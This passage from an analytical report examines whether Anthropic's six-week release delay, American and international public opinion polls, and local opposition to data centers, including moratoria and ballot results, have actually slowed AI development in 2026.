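Researchers could allow for this by also measuring companies that did not slow down. Suppose Anthropic's rate rises from 2 to 2.2, while the other companies' rate rises from 1.5 to 2.2. The slowdown may have reduced Anthropic's rate by 0.5, the difference between the two increases. This assumes that Anthropic's rate would also have risen by 0.7 without the slowdown. The assumption could fail if the other companies hired Anthropic's researchers or won its customers because of the slowdown. The other companies might also slow down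 if they depend on copying Anthropic's methods.

A single six-week delay moves later models back by up to six weeks but does not change the rate of improvement after that, while the 14-day waiting rule would reduce the rate for as long as it lasted. One late release could fit either pattern, so researchers would need results from several models to distinguish them.

Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether leaders' beliefs affect what their companies do than OpenAI's September delay, which followed a security failure. A company might fix such a failure whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but he may have been responding to public pressure or preparing for regulation. Researchers would therefore also want internal records of how the company made the decision and what it would otherwise have done.

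They would also need to know what Anthropic used its computing power for. If it spent the six weeks improving its existing models, the delay would change its schedule more than its pace. Better benchmarks would help too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of new models are getting harder to measure. Without better benchmarks, a company could seem to slow down only because its models were already scoring near the maximum.

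## Public opinion, and whether it has slowed AI

Most people have no say in when a company trains its next model, but they can refuse to use AI, vote for politicians who want to restrict it, or persuade a county board to turn down a data center, a large building full of computers that run AI systems. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in 2026 local opponents stopped many data centers, but neither fact proves that AI developed more slowly as a result.

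### What Americans think

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. NORC recruits its panel at random and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so there is little doubt that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view.

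The poll began 12 days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, when the dangers of AI were in the news, so some of the 64% may have been reacting to that month's events. People in that group may also have meant different things by "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, and then brought up the *Terminator* films. Retraining and wage insurance might satisfy someone who worries about losing a job, but not someone who worries about humans losing control of AI.

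Only about half of adults gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, President Trump's stated reason for not slowing down.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) is the best record of how public opinion has changed over time. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

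| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

(In 2021 the question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so the first row is not quite comparable.)

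Nearly all the rise in the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI came in about eight months, after the release of ChatGPT. That share has hardly moved since the summer of 2023, though AI systems have improved enormously. Worry may still have grown along with AI's abilities, because the question records only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. On a more specific question, the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs in either year.

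The same person can have great hopes for AI and still fear it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, while 64% feared that it would cost people their jobs. Another 2026 survey, of more than 7,300 adults, produced an overall score of 42 out of 100, with lower scores meaning more negative views of AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. The division into techno-utopians and pessimists therefore describes activists better than the public.

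### Other countries

Americans are unusually skeptical of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys in more than 30 countries. In most of them, a majority thinks AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, although nervousness is growing. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and trust their own governments the most to regulate AI. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI.

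China is also among the optimistic countries. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country's population as a whole, so the true gap is probably smaller. Some respondents there may also be reluctant to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

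Money, chips and researchers evidently matter much more than public acceptance for where people develop AI. The United States has the leading companies, although AI is less popular there than in countries like Indonesia and Thailand, where large majorities approve of it. If acceptance largely determined the pace of AI, the United States should have fallen behind those countries. Acceptance could still affect how fast people develop AI in the countries where they already do so.

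### AI researchers and company staff

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they did not give the same chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable until 2116. The forecasts are 69 years apart, though the two events sound nearly the same. AI has advanced so much since then that both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

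Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. American public opinion in 2026 was far more lopsided, with eight people saying AI was moving too fast for every one who said it was moving too slowly. But the two surveys asked different questions three years apart.

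In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about AI that could have experiences, such as seeing or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The two groups' forecasts of when such AI would exist did not differ significantly, but 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate it immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. Groups with similar forecasts can therefore disagree about policy, at least on this narrow subject.

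Anthropic's employees and the public do expect different futures. In August 2026 Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions:

| Belief | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (of workers) | Over half |
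| A task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% (of those who use AI at work) | 59% |

Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to agree on what capable AI would do to jobs but disagree on how capable it will be. Sacher and colleagues also put people's answers into an economic model. The beliefs of the median member of the public implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, more than twice the usual rate, and those of the median employee implied 17.1%.

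Anthropic's staff may be right, since they see models before the public does. But they also chose to work at an AI company and benefit if it succeeds. The survey cannot show whether their views come from what they have learned at the company or from what they already believed when they applied.

It is just as hard to tell whether knowledge causes concern among researchers. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main theses in the case for existential risk. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who read them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

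### Who wants to slow AI down

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines what predicts support for slowing AI development or banning its most advanced forms, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Age, sex, income and similar traits, together with exposure to AI, explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding people's trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding how dangerous they thought AI was raised it to 46%.

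Perceived danger was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. Someone one standard deviation more worried than average (roughly, more worried than five people in six) was about half a standard deviation more supportive, with the other factors held constant. This is unsurprising, because thinking that AI is harmful and wanting less of it are almost the same opinion. It is also unclear which came first, since a person might oppose AI because their friends do and then tell a pollster that it is dangerous.

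Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust the government are more likely to favor regulation, but this is true only after adjusting for their other attitudes. Before the adjustment, the three-question index of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05), and the one question directly about trust had a negative correlation (−0.28). People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, which makes them less supportive of a slowdown. Greater trust in government would therefore not necessarily increase public demand to slow AI.

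The people who worry most about AI may have changed since 2023. In that year's survey, political orientation made no difference to support for slowing AI, and older adults supported it more than younger ones. By September 2026, Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart, and Fortune reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Republicans may have followed Trump, who opposes a slowdown, and young people may be worried about starting a career. But the surveys asked different questions, and the 2023 survey compared people by political orientation, which is not quite the same as party.

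In Germany in 2023, support for legal requirements on AI already depended strongly on how people would vote and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reports this finding from telephone interviews with 1,506 people. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows between answers that help predict one another. Cremaschi and colleagues did not allow arrows from opinions about AI to voting intentions. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the diagram cannot show whether anyone chose a party because of AI.

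### What a poll leaves out

A single poll shows how many people hold a belief on a particular day, but not where they got it. Pew's six surveys don't show this either, because many different patterns of opinion change would produce the same totals. The share of mainly concerned people could have stayed at 52% from 2023 to 2026 because nobody changed their mind, or because 20% of the population stopped being mainly concerned while another 20% started. In the second case, beliefs would be spreading quickly even though the total stayed the same.

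The sudden rise in 2023 also has several possible explanations. Millions of people tried ChatGPT and could have reached their own conclusions. They also heard warnings from famous researchers, read alarming news and talked to one another. Pew uses a standing panel, so it could check how often each person changes their answer, but it would also need to know what that person's friends believed.

### Worried people who use AI anyway

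Worry has not stopped people from using AI. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025. Over the same period, the share who were mainly concerned about AI stayed at about half. Young adults were more worried than older people in the 2026 poll, but they were also the most likely to use AI in a 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

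People can worry about AI and still use it without contradicting themselves. One person who gives up chatbots does nothing noticeable to slow AI, but may fall behind at work. An accountant who thinks AI threatens her profession has more reason to learn it. Her subscription then helps pay for the next model, whatever she thinks of the company that makes it.

False beliefs may even make people more willing to use AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel report that people who know less about AI are usually more open to using it. They found this when comparing countries and when comparing individuals, including American students deciding whether to use AI for their assignments. Most people they asked expected the opposite.

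The less knowledgeable people were more likely to see AI as magical, though they did not think it was more capable or more ethical, and they did not fear it less. A program that writes a poem seems to do something only a human can do. This inspires awe in people who don't know that the program works by predicting one word after another, and less in people who do. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as analyzing test results, the more knowledgeable people were more receptive. This reversal supports the explanation, because if less knowledgeable people were simply less careful, they should have been more receptive to AI for every task.

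This is close to a case of a belief affecting acceptance whether or not it is true, since AI isn't magic but people want it more when it seems to be. However, people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in education, the kind of work they do and other ways, and the researchers could not control for all of these differences. Interest in trying something is also not the same as using it for years. The sense of magic should fade as chatbots become ordinary, so if it were the main reason people used AI, use should have fallen. Use has grown instead, so usefulness and habit probably matter more for regular users.

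### The fight over data centers

People who live near planned data centers may have slowed AI, but customers have not. A few hundred residents at a county meeting can stop a project worth billions of dollars, whereas one customer among hundreds of millions has almost no influence. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active groups opposing data centers grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

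Several organizations track what these groups achieve. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts both delays and cancellations. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* (2026) give figures for last year and early 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's spring figures. The climate company Relae counts only projects that community opposition has stopped, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers projects that developers or officials canceled after sustained local opposition.

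| Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | At least $156 billion | Data Center Watch |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double* |
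| July–September 2026 | Canceled | – | About $130 billion | Heatmap |
| January–September 2026 | Canceled | – | At least $260 billion | Heatmap |

The two totals for cancellations in the same three summer months differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects have a disclosed value. But a cancellation that follows protests may have another cause, such as a lender backing out. Local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and banned four through zoning, and opponents' responsibility is clearest for these 11. Developers withdrew the other five.

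Opposition was clearly greater in 2026 than in 2025, but it did not grow every quarter. Data Center Watch called the first quarter of 2026 a structural shift, not a temporary spike, but its count fell by 40% in the second quarter. Relae's count for the third quarter was more than double its count of seven a year earlier, and Heatmap also found that cancellations were increasing.

### Fear of AI, or fear of the electric bill

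Opponents of data centers mostly talk about electricity, water and noise. One resident quoted in Fortune complained that the utility's customers, not the developer, pay for improvements to the network. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas in November, said that data centers were "guzzling up all our water" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). These complaints would apply equally to a data center that stored family photographs. If they are the real reason for the opposition, then cheap power and quiet cooling would end it, and we can learn little from blocked projects about the effect of beliefs about AI.

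But people may give the reasons that are most likely to work. A zoning board can reject a building because it would drain the local aquifer, but generally not because the computers inside might help end humanity, so a resident who fears that outcome has good reason to talk about the aquifer. Respondents to the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analyzed were asked about a ban unrelated to water use, which would apply worldwide to data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Their average answer was 4.64 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), slightly in favor of a ban.

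Both kinds of complaint may come from a more general unease. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about anything specific that AI was doing. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought executives' public warnings about AI had added to people's anxiety. Both spoke at a Newsweek event, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

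An experiment could measure how much AI itself adds to people's opposition to a data center. Researchers would describe the same building to everyone, with the same noise and demand for water and power. They would tell each person, at random, that it would train advanced AI, store files, or serve as a factory. Any extra opposition to the AI version would be due to AI.

### Moratoria and state laws

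State politicians responded quickly to the local protests. In the first six weeks of 2026 they filed more than 300 bills about data centers, and legislators in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium, or temporary ban. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose one (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity and lasts up to a year. Its stated purpose is to protect the environment and the electric grid, not to slow AI (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

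A moratorium matters far more in Texas, where companies plan to build about a quarter of the country's new AI infrastructure. Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium that would last until the legislature passes protections for residents. Her Republican opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had already ordered a pause (Industrial Info Resources, *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers, Mirroring Growing U.S. Skepticism*). When both candidates move toward the same policy, voters have influenced it whoever wins, and comparing the winner's policies with the loser's would miss that influence.

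*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida that restricted data centers before anyone had proposed a specific project. The trackers will miss part of this effect, because a company that avoids such a place has no project there to cancel.

State laws about AI models have done less to slow development. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how quickly they train new models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Polls by that bill's supporters had found large majorities in favor of it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently in its own poll and found more opposition than support, so politicians would have had trouble telling what the public wanted.

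### Whether anyone votes on AI

People who doubt that the public will slow AI often argue that politicians can safely ignore an opinion that nobody votes on. The November 2026 elections offer some support for this argument. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. If the doubters are right, more money from the AI industry or from safety groups would influence politicians more than another poll in which most people want a slowdown.

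The side that wanted to limit data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in exit polls opposed building data centers in their community. Ballot measures tend to appear where opponents are already well organized, so the 41 places don't represent the whole country. Still, the side favoring limits would not have won almost every contest if voters didn't care about the issue.

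The two results are consistent. People voting for a governor have to weigh AI against prices, abortion, immigration and other issues, and AI is seldom their top concern. A ballot measure on AI involves only that issue, so a weakly held opinion can decide a local measure but hardly affect a race for Congress. Even 1% of voters can matter in a close race, though. If 1% of all voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between the candidates would change by two percentage points.

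Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, goes further and argues that anger about data centers helped the Democrats win control of Congress, while well-funded groups that favor faster AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. This is hard to establish, partly because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Although 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, many of them presumably disapproved of Trump in general. If data centers had been decisive, places that have them should have swung the most toward the Democrats, but the Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, found a mixed effect in rural counties.

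Politicians who conclude from an election that voters punish support for AI may act on that belief, which could slow the industry even if the belief is wrong. After the vote, some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on its Rules Committee, called for a national moratorium on new data centers.

### Lost computing power, or a new address

A canceled data center reduces the world's computing power only if nobody builds a replacement. Suppose a company needs one $10 billion site and applies in three counties, expecting some to refuse. Two refuse and the third approves. The trackers record $20 billion of canceled investment, but the company still gets all the computing power it wanted.

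The totals are also misleading when compared with a single year's spending. Heatmap compares its $260 billion of cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year. This doesn't show that opponents stopped about a quarter of the work, because a developer might have spread the cost of a canceled project over five years or never found the money at all.

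Construction has continued at a record pace. Data center capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the largest market, in the amount under construction. Construction seems to be moving from one region to another, although developers also go wherever they can get electricity.

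But only 1.4% of the capacity in those markets was vacant, which makes a real loss more likely. A company that lost a project in 2026 had almost no space to rent elsewhere. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. During such a shortage, a blocked data center leaves chips idle until another site is ready. If chips were scarce instead, companies could lose some sites and still use every chip they could buy.

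Local opposition, power shortages and slow permits can all delay data centers. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites a February 2026 estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due that year might be late. The estimate covers all three causes, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay comes from each. To do so, researchers could follow every canceled project for two years and record whether the same company built the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later.

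Even a permanent loss of computing power might delay AI by less than one would expect. If computing power doubled every year and opposition always kept it 10% below what it would otherwise have been, it would reach each level less than two months late. The delay would be longer if opposition slowed the growth itself. If computing power grew by 80% a year instead of 100%, it would take about six months longer to reach eight times its starting level, and the delay would keep increasing.

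Data centers both train new models and run chatbots for customers, so a company short of computing power can raise prices or limit use before it cuts research. Local opposition could therefore make AI scarcer and more expensive for the public for some time before it slowed the development of the most advanced systems. So far there is no sign that it has slowed that development, since AI improved unusually fast in the year when opponents stopped the most data centers.
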